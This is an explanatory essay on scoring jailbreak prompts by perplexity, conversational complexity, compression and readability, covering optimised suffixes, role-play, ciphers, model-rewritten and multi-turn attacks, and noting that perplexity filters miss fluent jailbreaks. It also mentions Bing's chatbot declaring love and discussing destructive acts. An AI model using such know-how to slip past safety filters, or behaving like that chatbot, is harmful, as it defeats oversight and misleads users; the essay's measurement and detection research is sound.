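# Measuring the complexity of jailbreak prompts with perplexity, lexical diversity, compression ratios and readability metrics

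## Jailbreak prompts and what their complexity could mean

A jailbreak prompt is a message written to get a large language model to give an answer that its safety training would have it refuse. Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and their developers train them to decline some requests, such as requests for help with building a weapon. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, similarly defines jailbreaks as attacks in which the model's own user tries to circumvent restrictions on its output.

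Researchers compute statistics from the wording of jailbreak prompts to judge how sophisticated the attacks are, whether they are becoming more so, and whether software can tell them from ordinary messages. Sophistication means the skill, knowledge or effort that went into a prompt. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) found that jailbreaks score much like ordinary conversations. Most people would expect jailbreaks to be more sophisticated, and Creo and colleagues compare the expected difference to that between robbing a bank and making a withdrawal at the counter. The importance of their result depends on what the scores measure, and they acknowledge that researchers have not agreed on any single metric of complexity. Even before chatbots, the physicists Gell-Mann and Lloyd thought it would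 take "a great many different concepts" to capture everything that people mean by "complexity".

Researchers also disagree about what counts as a jailbreak, and their definitions determine which texts they measure. Creo and colleagues count any conversation that ends in harmful, toxic or inappropriate content, whatever the user intended, because intent is hard to establish from a chat log. A user who swears at a chatbot and gets a foul-mouthed reply has carried out a jailbreak by their definition, but not by one based on intent, such as NIST's.

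### Types of jailbreak prompt

Jailbreak prompts come about in different ways, and the way affects how the text looks to a statistic.

An optimised suffix is a string of tokens that a search program finds and appends to a request. The program tries many candidate strings and keeps those that bring the model closer to complying. The search does not require the string to make sense, and it usually doesn't. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models*, note that defences against improbable text easily reject such strings. They also describe later search programs that aim for readable wording as well as compliance.

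Human-written jailbreaks typically use ordinary language, as in role-play, where the user asks the model to take on a character who has no restrictions. NIST also lists encodings and ciphers among the manual methods. People write these prompts too, but statistics computed on enciphered text will be close to those for noise.

In the remaining type, a language model rewrites the prompt. One model drafts an attack, the target model responds, a judge rates the response, and the first model revises the attack based on the rating. These prompts tend to be fluent because a language model wrote them, and a person may have spent no time on each one.

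*JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) still uses these three categories, along with two others: implicit jailbreaks, where the request is left unstated, and multi-turn jailbreaks, where the attack unfolds over several messages. Multi-turn attacks are difficult to score because each message may look harmless when scored separately.

### Tokens and next-token prediction

Several of the scores can only be computed with a language model. Before the model processes a text, software splits it into tokens, each a word or part of a word. A common word is often a single token, while a rare name or a misspelling is split into several. Different model families use different token vocabularies, so the same message can be 40 tokens long for one model and 46 for another.

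In its initial training, a language model learns to predict the next token. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the probabilities add up to one. After the words "Name two ways to", a model might give a moderate probability to "improve", a small one to "aerate" and almost none to "Tuesday".

To score a message, the researcher feeds the finished text to the model without generating a reply and records the probability the model assigned to each token given the ones before it. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole text (Melamed, McCabe and colleagues, 2023, *Prompts have evil twins*). If three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, their combined probability is 0.01. The product shrinks with every further token, so a long message always has a tiny probability, however plain its wording. The scores therefore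 average over tokens.

They also use logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The negative logarithm of a token's probability is its surprisal, which is close to zero when the model gave the token a probability near 1 and large when the probability was low. *Interpreting Classical Readability Formulae as Surprisal* (Ehara, 2026) puts the surprisal of the average English word at about 10.5 bits, based on word frequency alone, without context. That is a probability of about 1 in 1,500, roughly the chance of guessing ten or eleven coin flips correctly in a row.

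All of these probabilities depend on the model. A model trained on plenty of Hungarian may assign a Hungarian sentence a much higher probability than a model that was not.

### Four meanings of "complex"

People who call a prompt complex may mean that it took effort or skill to produce, that its wording is statistically unusual, that it is hard to read, or that the idea behind it is clever.

Of the possible meanings of complexity, only effort can be timed. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has its own experts attack the safeguards of leading systems. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness in the earlier system, but over 7 hours and a newly developed attack to break the later one. This measurement uses no text statistics. However, the time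 reflects the strength of the defence as well as the quality of the prompt, and seven hours of trial and error could in principle produce a prompt of one short paragraph.

When nobody has recorded how long an attacker spent on a jailbreak, researchers need another measure of effort. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, used the number of tokens that a jailbreak adds to a request. Across 28 jailbreaks, those that added more tokens also tended to reduce the model's performance on test questions more, with a rank correlation of 0.69 (1 would be perfect agreement). After they controlled for token count, perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable the wording is) had a correlation of only 0.13 with the loss in performance, and chance could easily produce a value that small. These results are stronger evidence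 about how jailbreaks burden a model than about the attacker's effort, since anyone can paste in a thousand words within seconds.

Wording is statistically unusual when a language model assigns it a low probability. Random keystrokes are therefore extremely unusual, even though typing them takes no skill.

Reading difficulty concerns a human reader. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) draws a related distinction from linguistics between formal complexity, which is how elaborate a grammatical structure is, and processing complexity, which is the effort it takes a language user to process it. Unusual wording and difficult reading overlap. Ehara shows that the syllable count in a readability formula behaves roughly like a measure of word rarity, because long words tend to be rare, but this explanation does not fit the count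 of words per sentence. In a comparison based on readers' eye movements, *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods* (2025) found that measures from information theory, which include surprisal, were among the strongest predictors of reading ease. Still, a standard clause from an insurance contract can be hard for a person to read and highly predictable to a model trained on thousands of copies of it.

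The cleverness of the idea behind a prompt is the hardest kind of complexity to measure from the surface of the text. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) uses a language model to label malicious requests as simple or complex, and its instructions reserve "complex" for requests that a person without specialised knowledge would not have thought of. The model is told to disregard length, formality and polish, and to label doubtful cases as simple. The label covers what the attacker asks for, but not how cleverly the attacker gets around the safety training. Readability scores are not a substitute. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026), a study of the demands that chatbot answers place on users, uses one as an indicator of surface difficulty and states that it does not directly measure conceptual complexity.

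The harmless messages "Name two ways to aerate soil." and "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno" show how much these meanings can differ. Melamed and colleagues found the second with a program that searched for a string that would draw the same answers from a model as the first. They call such strings evil twins. On their measure of how much the model's answers differ, where zero means no difference, the garbled string scored 3.7. A readable alternative, "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", which GPT-4 had reconstructed from the answers, scored 19.4. The wording helps explain this, since the readable version dropped the number two, while the garbled one contains "aerate soil", the beginning of "ways", and "két", which is Hungarian for "two".

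Both soil messages express the same simple idea, but one is worded ordinarily and the other is extremely improbable text. A child could read the plain question, while its twin would be hard for anyone to read, although a formula that counts syllables would still assign it a school grade. The question takes a few seconds to type, whereas producing its twin took a lot of computing but no writing skill. The two messages get similar answers, but the model may process them differently. *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024) cites earlier work in which machine-found prompts often took a different path through a model's layers than comparable natural text did.

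Simply worded questions that are hard to answer are just as easy to find. "Why is the sky dark at night?" has common words, an ordinary construction and a reading level suitable for small children, but it occupied astronomers for centuries.

### What researchers use the scores for

Researchers can use complexity scores to compare groups of users or periods of time. *Do Anything Now* (2023), an early study of jailbreak prompts shared online, found that they averaged 555 tokens, one and a half times the length of regular prompts, and that they grew longer from month to month. Noisy scores can still be useful for this kind of comparison, because errors on individual messages tend to cancel out over thousands of them. But the comparison is misleading if the averages shift with no change in anyone's skill, which may happen if users in later months write in other languages or paste in longer documents.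 A researcher who wants to conclude that attackers have become more sophisticated needs separate evidence that the score tracks sophistication.

Researchers also use scores to describe how fluent an attack is. *One Leak Away* (2025) uses the average perplexity of each attack method's prompts to indicate how natural they read, with 150 as the reference line. This use is less demanding because the score only has to track how natural the wording is. But the figure means little unless readers know which model produced the probabilities, and an average can hide a few unreadable prompts among many smooth ones.

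Detection requires the most accuracy, because a detector has to judge each message as it arrives, so errors no longer cancel out, and it must leave nearly all ordinary messages alone. Some ordinary messages look very much like attacks. The harmless examples in *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) include a request that the chatbot play a gameshow host and ask trivia questions about cats, and a pasted settings file with several lines that begin with the word "Ignore". But a detector's scores don't have to measure sophistication. Any large difference between ordinary messages and the attacks in question is enough. Perplexity filters, for example, are suited to catching unreadable suffixes, but in *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) one such filter never flagged fluent jailbreaks.

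### The four families of scores

Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. Lexical diversity measures how varied the vocabulary is, most simply by dividing the number of different words by the total number of words. A compression ratio measures how much a general-purpose compression program, such as one that makes zip files, can shrink the text by exploiting its repetitions. Readability metrics use the length of sentences and words to estimate the school grade a reader would need to understand the text.

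Perplexity mainly reflects unusual wording, readability metrics mainly reflect how hard a text is to read, and lexical diversity and compression ratios both reflect repetition. None of the four accounts for the author's time or the quality of the idea. They can also give conflicting results for the same text. The two soil messages each have six words and no repeats, so their lexical diversity is identical, and both are too short to compress much. The garbled one would get a higher school grade level because its invented words have more syllables. Its perplexity would also be far higher, and that is the only one of the four scores that would reflect the fact that the message is not English.

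## Defining complexity as the information a user must supply

When nobody has timed an attacker, the amount of information in the attacker's messages might serve as a substitute. *Conversational Complexity for Assessing Risk in Large Language Models* (Burden, Cebrian and Hernandez-Orallo, 2024) defines complexity as the amount of information a user has to give a chatbot before it produces a particular harmful answer. Almost anyone could stumble on an answer that takes only a few obvious words, but fewer people will reach one that takes a long and unlikely series of instructions.

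### Kolmogorov complexity

The definition starts from Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that prints a given text and then stops. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, give the example of ten thousand 1s in a row. A one-line program can print them in a loop, so their complexity is tiny. The digits of pi look random but are also simple in this sense, because a short program can calculate them.

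Most texts can't be produced by a program much shorter than themselves, because there are far fewer short programs than long texts. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of binary digits has a program more than ten digits shorter than itself. A string produced by coin tosses therefore almost always has a complexity about equal to its own length, and random keystrokes come out at the top of the scale. Grünwald and Vitányi describe a refinement that divides a text's description into a structural part and a random part, and treats only the structural part as meaningful. Burden and colleagues use the total of both parts.

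The length of the shortest program also depends on the programming language. A translator program of fixed length can convert any program from one language to another, so switching languages changes the complexity of any text by at most the same constant. This constant hardly matters for a text of millions of characters, but it can exceed the complexity of a prompt of a few dozen characters, so Grünwald and Vitányi see little meaning in saying that a particular string has a complexity of, say, 300. Scores for short prompts can be compared only if they use the same reference language.

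No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every text. Suppose a million-bit program could. A second program, only slightly longer, could use it to check all possible texts in order and print the first one with a complexity of at least a billion bits. But by definition, no program shorter than a billion bits can print that text, so the first program cannot exist.

Researchers can still find upper limits on a text's complexity. A compressed file and the software that unpacks it together form a program that prints the text, so their combined size is at least the text's complexity. But there is no general way to tell how much larger it is.

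### The length and complexity of a conversation

Burden and colleagues apply these ideas to the user's half of a conversation. They define conversational length as the total length of the user's messages, excluding the chatbot's replies, in characters, tokens or bits. In their harmless example, a user asks for the capital of France and then for its population. The two questions total 53 characters, or 424 bits at 8 bits per character.

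Conversational complexity is the Kolmogorov complexity of the same messages:

CC = K(u₁) + K(u₂ | h₁) + … + K(uₙ | hₙ₋₁)

Here u₁ is the user's first message, h₁ is the conversation up to the end of the first reply, and so on. The vertical bar means "given". The complexity of one text given another is the length of the shortest program that prints the first text when given the second as input. In the French example, the second question can refer to Paris with just "its" because the earlier exchange already mentioned the city.

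Burden and colleagues also make the user the "reference machine", so K depends on what that user knows and can do, whereas the theory usually aims for a number that depends only on the text. Linguists call these two approaches relative and absolute complexity. *Is Word Order Responsive to Morphology?* defines absolute complexity as the length of the shortest description, regardless of who uses the language, and relative complexity as the difficulty for a particular speaker, hearer or learner.

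A user may take a roundabout route to an answer, so a single conversation is a poor guide to how well the chatbot is protected. Burden and colleagues therefore define minimum conversational length and minimum conversational complexity as the lowest length and the lowest complexity, each taken over all conversations that obtain the answer. Only a minimum corresponds to what a user must supply, because the complexity of one recorded conversation also includes any incidental details, such as the names a user invents for role-play characters.

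Nobody can calculate these minima in practice, because the search would have to cover every possible conversation. Researchers have only recorded conversations. The lowest value among them is again an upper limit on the true minimum, and further attempts may lower that limit.

### From surprisal to complexity

To calculate a number, Burden and colleagues use a language model as a stand-in for the user. They add up the surprisal of every token in the user's messages, given the conversation so far. They justify this with arithmetic coding, which uses a model's predictions to compress a file. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) explains the method in detail. Arithmetic coding works as follows for a text of three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1.

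1. The encoder takes the numbers from 0 to 1 and divides them among all the tokens in the vocabulary, in proportion to their probabilities. The first token of the text gets half of the range, say from 0 to 0.5.
2. The encoder divides that stretch according to the probabilities for the second position. The second token gets a fifth of it, say from 0.1 to 0.2.
3. The third token gets a tenth of the new stretch, say from 0.15 to 0.16. The width is now 0.01, the probability of the whole text.
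4. The encoder writes down enough binary digits to single out a stretch that lies entirely between 0.15 and 0.16. Every further digit halves the stretch. Seven digits are too few here, but the eight digits 00100111 single out the numbers from about 0.1523 to 0.1563.

The summed surprisal of a text's tokens is the negative base-2 logarithm of the text's probability. It equals the number of times the range from 0 to 1 must be halved to become as narrow as that probability. In the example, the surprisals are 1, 2.32 and 3.32 bits, which add up to 6.64, and the code has 8 digits. The code never needs to be more than 2 bits longer than the summed surprisal, however long the text is. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) also uses this bound.

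A decoder with the same model can repeat the divisions and recover the tokens one by one. The decoder, the model and the code together make up a program that prints the text, and therefore:

Kolmogorov complexity ≤ summed surprisal + 2 bits + size of the decoder and the model

The last term, the size of the model, is very large. Delétang and colleagues used Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter language model from Meta, to compress a gigabyte of Wikipedia text in short chunks. The model reduced the text to 8.9% of its original size, compared with 48.1% for the general-purpose program gzip on the same chunks. Once they added the size of the model, the figure for Llama 2 rose to 1,408.9%. Burden and colleagues leave out the model's size, which amounts to assuming that the user already has everything the model learned in training. This doesn't affect comparisons between messages scored by the same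 model, because the omitted term is the same for each message.

However, the upper limit can be much too high. A message in a simple cipher can be described briefly by giving the plain sentence and the enciphering rule, but it will have a high surprisal if the model does not pick up the rule. Similarly, an optimised suffix is extremely improbable text, but in principle anyone who has the target model can describe it briefly by giving the search program and its starting settings.

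### Three conversations with the same result

Burden and colleagues compare three conversations in which users obtain the same dangerous instructions. One user puts the request in a long fictional scene, a second sends a short string that looks like code, and a third sends two short messages in plain English. The table gives the results in bits, along with two rows derived from those results.

| | Long story | Coded string | Plain exchange |
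|---|---|---|---|
| Original length | 2,224 | 128 | 504 |
| After compression with zlib | 1,480 | 128 | 408 |
| Summed surprisal, GPT-2 | 354 | 108 | 103 |
| Summed surprisal, GPT-3 | 313 | 115 | 100 |
| Summed surprisal, Llama 2 | 352 | 134 | 115 |
| Number of characters | 278 | 16 | 63 |
| GPT-2 bits per character | 1.27 | 6.75 | 1.63 |

The lengths must be in bits, not bytes as the original caption says, because the plain exchange has 63 characters, and 63 times 8 is 504.

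The long story is by far the most complex of the three by GPT-2's total, but the least complex per character, with the coded string more than five times as dense. The total reflects how much information the user supplied, so a long message can score high even if its words are ordinary. The average reflects how unusual the wording is. Perplexity is also an average measure, since it is based on the mean surprisal per token. Whether jailbreaks appear to be getting more complex can therefore depend on which measure is used. If users start to paste in longer but plainer texts, the total will rise while the average falls.

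The coded string is the shortest of these three conversations, but the plain exchange has the lowest summed surprisal. Burden and colleagues consider the plain exchange the most worrying because it takes so little effort and could easily occur in real use, whereas they say the coded string requires specialised knowledge or tools. That difference is hard to see in the summed surprisals, which are only 5 bits apart with GPT-2 and 19 bits apart with Llama 2. The coded string has a low total mainly because it is short.

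zlib, a standard compression program, even makes the coded string much the simplest of the three, since it can only exploit repetition and here it saves nothing. Llama 2 needs 134 bits for the string, which is 6 more than the uncompressed text. Language models can do worse than no compression at all on text that is unlike their training data. Delétang and colleagues saw the same with random data, which grew to 103.2% of its original size with Llama 2.

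### The study of red-teaming conversations

Burden and colleagues used a dataset from Anthropic to test whether complexity goes together with harm more generally. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how 324 paid crowdworkers produced its 38,961 conversations by trying to make an AI assistant say harmful things, a practice known as red teaming. A separate model scored each of the assistant's replies for harmlessness, and the lowest score in a conversation became the score for the whole conversation.

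Burden and colleagues labelled the lowest-scoring 20% of conversations harmful and the highest-scoring 20% harmless, then compared the two groups. The harmful conversations tended to be somewhat longer and more complex, and more of them had extreme values. But the groups overlapped a great deal, and Burden and colleagues conclude that neither measure can identify harm by itself.

They then trained classifiers that used a conversation's length and complexity to predict whether it was harmful, with one classifier for each of the four types of assistant the crowdworkers had talked to. The first type was a plain model with no safety training. The second was trained by context distillation to behave as if it had just read examples of helpful and harmless conversations. The third was trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewarded replies that people would prefer. The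 fourth used rejection sampling, which generated 16 replies and showed the crowdworker only the two least harmful.

| Type of assistant | Harmful | Harmless | AUC | Brier score | Brier score of the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 1,401 | 361 | 0.818 | 0.108 | 0.163 |
| Context distillation | 6,211 | 1,385 | 0.737 | 0.115 | 0.149 |
| RLHF | 158 | 3,580 | 0.622 | 0.044 | 0.041 |
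| Rejection sampling | 22 | 2,467 | 0.455 | 0.010 | 0.009 |

The AUC is the chance that the classifier ranks a random harmful conversation above a random harmless one, so random guessing scores 0.5. The Brier score is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, and lower is better. The baseline always predicts the overall share of harmful conversations.

The classifier worked fairly well for the plain model and less well for context distillation. For RLHF, it ranked conversations a little better than chance, but its probabilities were slightly worse than the baseline's. The rejection sampling result is no evidence either way because there were only 22 harmful cases. The baseline's Brier scores are what we would expect if the data included only the top and bottom fifths. The data therefore apparently left out the less clear-cut conversations in between, on which the classifiers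 would probably do worse.

There is also reason for caution because all the conversations in the dataset are attempted attacks, so "harmless" mostly means that an attack failed. The study compares successful attacks with unsuccessful ones and includes no ordinary messages. Creo and colleagues, including Cebrian, later compared attacks with ordinary messages and found no marked difference.

The scoring method alone could also produce a link between length and harm. A conversation's score is that of its lowest-scoring reply, so every extra turn is another opportunity for a bad score. If each reply had a 10% chance of being seriously harmful, a conversation with four replies would have a 34% chance of containing at least one seriously harmful reply. Ganguli and colleagues report that using the average instead of the minimum made no significant difference to their results, but they were mainly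 comparing types of model, not long conversations with short ones.

When the four types of assistant are pooled, a difference between the harmful and harmless groups may also partly reflect which assistant the crowdworkers were talking to. Context distillation accounts for about 80% of the harmful group, while RLHF and rejection sampling account for more than three quarters of the harmless group. The harmful conversations still tended to be more complex when each assistant was compared separately.

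The attacks are a narrow selection. About 50 crowdworkers wrote some 80% of them, and the dataset contains no role-play attacks, although Ganguli and colleagues found in their own informal tests that these worked.

### What complexity adds to length

In a sample of 5,000 conversations from the two groups, Burden and colleagues found a correlation of 0.949 between complexity and length, so length accounts for about 90% of the variation in complexity. This is expected because each additional token adds its surprisal to the total.

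The classifier's results are hard to interpret because Burden and colleagues report no classifier trained on length alone, so length could explain all of its success. Their analysis of how quickly long and complex conversations become rare gives this some support. The harmful and harmless groups differed more clearly in length than in complexity, and they suggest that complexity may be the subtler signal. A direct test would train one classifier on length and another on length plus average surprisal per token. If both had the same AUC, complexity would add nothing on this dataset.

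The same doubt applies to Burden and colleagues' analysis of a February 2023 conversation in which the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose got Microsoft's Bing chatbot to declare its love and talk about destructive acts. They computed the summed surprisal of each of Roose's messages. It jumped when he brought up a "shadow self" and dropped for a while when he changed the subject. They see the jumps as a sign of the effort that goes into a probing question, but the probing question they quote is also several times longer than the simple ones, and they did not correct for length.

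The correlation between complexity and length may be lower in other datasets. The crowdworkers wrote in English, mostly in conversations of one to four turns, and text of the same kind tends to have a similar surprisal per character, so complexity in such a dataset almost has to track length. A collection that also contained ciphers, optimised suffixes and highly repetitive prompts would show a larger difference between the two, as the coded string does. Even then, average surprisal would identify the unusual texts more directly than total surprisal.

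### A language model as a stand-in for the user

The definition is based on what a user knows, but the calculation uses what a language model has learned. Llama 2's training data covered far more than any person could read, so a technical term from chemistry may have a low surprisal for the model even though most users have never heard of it. A typing error also distorts the measure, because it raises the surprisal but takes the user no extra effort. There is also no single user for a model to imitate, since a chemist and a schoolchild would find different messages easy to write.

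Burden and colleagues acknowledge that Llama 2 may represent human writing poorly. They also report that small tests with GPT-2 and GPT-3.5 gave similar results, and all three models in their table rank the three conversations in the same order. This agreement is some evidence that the results do not depend on the choice of model, but it does not show that the models match people. Models with similar training data can be expected to agree with each other even where they all differ from human users.

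Research on simulated users suggests that surprisal from a model trained on real users' messages would be a better estimate of how likely a user is to type something. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) found that assistant models are bad at playing the user when prompted to, and recommends using models trained on users' messages instead. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), one assistant was trained with a simulator of this kind and another with a role-playing model. People preferred the first assistant in 57.3% of comparisons. Surprisal from such a simulator would still not measure how hard a message is to think of.

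Another difficulty is that the minimum conversational complexity takes account of only one wording, although many can obtain the same answer. Each choice between synonyms adds to the surprisal, even though the user makes it without effort. If 1,000 equally likely messages all obtain the answer, the chance of sending any one of them is 1,000 times the chance of sending a particular one, a difference of about 10 bits.

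Burden and colleagues also propose a risk estimate that includes every conversation. They multiply the harm of each conversation by 2 to the power of minus its complexity and add up the results, so each extra bit halves a conversation's weight. In the red-teaming data, the simplest harmful conversation had a complexity of 43.7 bits for the plain model and 73.5 bits for rejection sampling, which gives the first about a billion times the weight of the second. The gap is partly due to the small number of harmful conversations with rejection sampling, since a larger sample would probably have included a simpler one.

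The estimate assumes that each extra bit of complexity halves the probability that a user will send a message. Burden and colleagues concede that this may not hold, since some people deliberately write complicated messages to get around the safeguards, in which case the formula may underestimate the risk.

### Copied prompts

A more serious exception is the user who pastes in a jailbreak prompt from a website. Taken literally, the definition handles this case well, because complexity is relative to what the user knows, and this user has the web page. If the page lists 1,000 prompts, about 10 bits are enough to specify one, since 10 binary digits can distinguish 1,024 items.

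Summed surprisal gives a very different number. At an illustrative 3 bits per token, the average 555-token prompt in *Do Anything Now* comes to 1,665 bits. This counts every token as if the user had composed the whole text from scratch. It also overcounts when attackers reuse their own work. Ganguli and colleagues noticed that some crowdworkers used a template and changed only a couple of words each time. Each new version took almost no thought, but summed surprisal counts the full template again in every conversation.

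A widely shared prompt can also enter the training data of later language models. Such a model may predict most of the prompt after the first few words, which brings the summed surprisal closer to the information needed to copy the prompt. An older model would give the same prompt a much higher score. If a researcher scores several years of jailbreaks with one model, famous prompts from before its training may therefore look simple and later ones complex, even if attackers have not become more skilled.

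How to treat copies depends on the purpose of the measurement. To judge how easily the public can obtain a harmful answer, a researcher needs to measure the sender's effort, which is small for a prompt that anyone can find with a search engine. The researcher could place a collection of known jailbreaks before each message when computing its surprisal, which approximates the message's complexity given that collection. To judge sophistication, the researcher needs to measure the original author's work and should count it once, however many people pasted the prompt. Removing duplicates and near-duplicates helps avoid repeat counting, but it cannot recover how long the author spent on the prompt.

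## Computing perplexity

Perplexity is the exponential of the mean surprisal per token, so unlike summed surprisal it does not grow simply because a text is longer:

PPL = exp((s₁ + s₂ + … + sₜ) / t)

Here t is the number of tokens, and sᵢ is the surprisal of the i-th token given the tokens before it. *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (Alon and Kamfonas, 2023) used this formula to score jailbreak prompts.

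### A worked example

Suppose a model splits "Name two ways to aerate soil." into seven tokens and gives them the probabilities below. The surprisals use natural logarithms.

| Token | Probability | Surprisal | Perplexity of the text so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 0.001 | 6.91 | 1,000 |
| two | 0.02 | 3.91 | 224 |
| ways | 0.1 | 2.30 | 79 |
| to | 0.5 | 0.69 | 32 |
| aerate | 0.0005 | 7.60 | 72 |
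| soil | 0.4 | 0.92 | 41 |
| . | 0.5 | 0.69 | 27 |

The surprisals add up to 23.03, so their mean is 3.29 and the perplexity is exp(3.29), or about 27. A model that gave equal probability to 27 possible tokens at every step would have the same perplexity. With base-2 logarithms the mean is 4.75 bits, and 2 to the power of 4.75 is also about 27, so the base makes no difference as long as the exponential matches it.

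One word can change the perplexity of a short text considerably. If the message had "improve" instead of "aerate", and the model gave "improve" a probability of 0.05 while the other words' probabilities stayed the same, the perplexity would be 14.

Perplexity also depends on whether the software counts the first token. Many programs skip it because the model has nothing to predict it from. In this example, skipping it would lower the perplexity from 27 to 15. The difference is negligible in a message of 500 tokens, but a researcher who mixes scores that count the first token with scores that skip it will get misleading results for short messages.

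Some studies, including Creo and colleagues' comparison of jailbreaks with ordinary conversations, report the mean surprisal itself, which is the logarithm of the perplexity. The logarithm is also better for averaging over a group of messages. Two messages with perplexities of 30 and 10,000 have an average perplexity of 5,015, which depends almost entirely on the larger value. Averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 548.

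### Choosing the scoring model

A researcher can score each prompt with the attacker's target model, as Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) did in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*. This takes very little extra compute, since the model already calculates the probabilities when it processes the prompt. But the researcher needs access to those probabilities, and many commercial services return only the generated text.

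Perplexity scores from different target models are also not comparable. Jain and colleagues scored the same collection of ordinary instructions with five small open models. For each model, they set a threshold at the highest perplexity it gave to any of a list of plainly worded harmful requests. Fewer than 3% of the ordinary instructions exceeded the threshold with Falcon, compared with 11% with Vicuna. The models evidently differ in which texts they assign low probability, not just in how high their scores are overall.

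The alternative is to score everything with one model unrelated to the target. La Cava and Tagarelli (2026) do this in *Luminol-AIDetect* to detect machine-written text, using the same small open model regardless of which system produced the text. Small open models take little compute to run, and anyone can download the same one and repeat the measurement. Creo and colleagues scored all their conversations with Gemma-3-1B, a Google model with about a billion parameters. Alon and Kamfonas used GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and the filter described in NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection* still uses a larger version of GPT-2 for scoring.

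Using the same model to score every message prevents differences between scorers from affecting a comparison of two groups, but gaps in what the model learned can still affect it. GPT-2 predates ChatGPT by three years, so it assigns low probability to the name "ChatGPT" and to other words that have become common since. In a study of prompts from several years, new vocabulary could therefore raise perplexity over time. A newer model reduces this problem, but its training data may include famous old jailbreaks, which would lower their perplexity. Both errors would make attacks appear to grow more complex.

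Despite these errors, a fixed open model is the better choice for comparing groups or periods, because a researcher can check for them by repeating the scoring with a second model. Published figures need to include the exact version of the scoring model and whether it is the original or was further trained as a chatbot, since that training changes the probabilities.

### The effect of the tokenizer

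Perplexity is an average per token, so it depends on how many tokens the tokenizer splits the text into. Suppose two models assign the same total probability to a message, with a summed surprisal of 138. If one model's tokenizer splits it into 40 tokens and the other's into 46, the first perplexity is exp(138/40), or 31.5, and the second is exp(138/46), or 20.1. The models predicted the text equally well, and their perplexities differ only because their tokenizers split it differently.

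The same effect occurs with numbers within a message. A random three-digit number has a thousand possible values, from 000 to 999. Its perplexity is 1,000 if it is a single token and 10 per token if each digit is a separate token, though the summed surprisal is 6.9 nats in both cases.

Dividing the summed surprisal by the number of characters or bytes, instead of tokens, removes this dependence. This is the right correction whenever a study compares scores from models with different tokenizers. It also helps with languages in unfamiliar scripts, where a tokenizer may split one character into several tokens. The later tokens can be easy to predict from the first, so a language that barely appears in the model's training data may get a misleadingly moderate perplexity per token.

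Tokenizers split unusual text into more pieces, so the number of tokens per byte is somewhat informative on its own. Creo and colleagues included it as a separate metric and found that it correlated moderately with mean surprisal.

### Earlier messages as context

The perplexity of a follow-up message depends on whether the model's context includes the earlier turns. For example, "And its population?" is easier to predict after a question about the capital of France than at the start of a conversation.

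Burden and colleagues include the conversation so far because they want to know how much new information each message adds. Scoring each message without context is better for testing whether its wording is unusual in itself. The two methods can give different results for attacks that unfold over several messages. Each message may follow naturally from the last, and so have low surprisal in context, even if it would be odd as the first message of a new chat.

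The context also includes the system prompt, the instructions that a company places before every conversation with its chatbot. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, give the model the system prompt first but average only over the tokens of the user's message. This is sensible because the system prompt is the same for everyone, so including it in the average would pull all scores towards the same value, especially those of the shortest messages.

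In some attacks, the text to score is content that the AI assistant retrieves, rather than the user's message. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) covers emails that contain hidden instructions for an assistant, and its perplexity filter examines the retrieved email.

Long texts can exceed a model's maximum input, which is 1,024 tokens for GPT-2. Cutting off the excess is simplest but leaves part of the message unscored. La Cava and Tagarelli instead process the text in overlapping windows, typically moving forward by half the maximum length each time, and count each token once. After the first window, GPT-2 therefore scores 512 new tokens at a time, with the previous 512 as context.

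### The averaging rule

Many messages combine very different kinds of text, such as a question followed by a pasted error log. The perplexity of the whole message can be calculated from the perplexities of its parts.

Suppose the first part has n₁ tokens and the second has n₂. By definition, the logarithm of a part's perplexity is its summed surprisal divided by its number of tokens. The summed surprisal of the first part is therefore n₁ × log PPL₁, and that of the second is n₂ × log PPL₂. Adding the two sums and dividing by the total number of tokens gives:

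log PPL = (n₁ × log PPL₁ + n₂ × log PPL₂) / (n₁ + n₂)

The log perplexity of a text is the average of its parts' log perplexities, weighted by length. This is exact if the model scores each part with the preceding text as context, and approximate if it scores the parts separately.

A message might consist of a 15-token question with a perplexity of 30, followed by 20 tokens of pasted machine output with a perplexity of 10,000. The weighted average of the logarithms is (15 × 3.40 + 20 × 9.21) / 35, or 6.72, so the perplexity of the message is about 830. If the message also contained 300 tokens with a perplexity of 20, its perplexity would be about 30. Without the machine output, this longer message would have a perplexity of about 20, so the 20 extremely improbable tokens raise its perplexity by only about 10.

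A perplexity of 30 is ordinary. *Detecting out of distribution text with surprisal and entropy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, includes GPT-2 scores for a standard collection of reading-test questions, most of which lie between about 10 and 90. Most of the human-written jailbreaks in the post score between 20 and 60.

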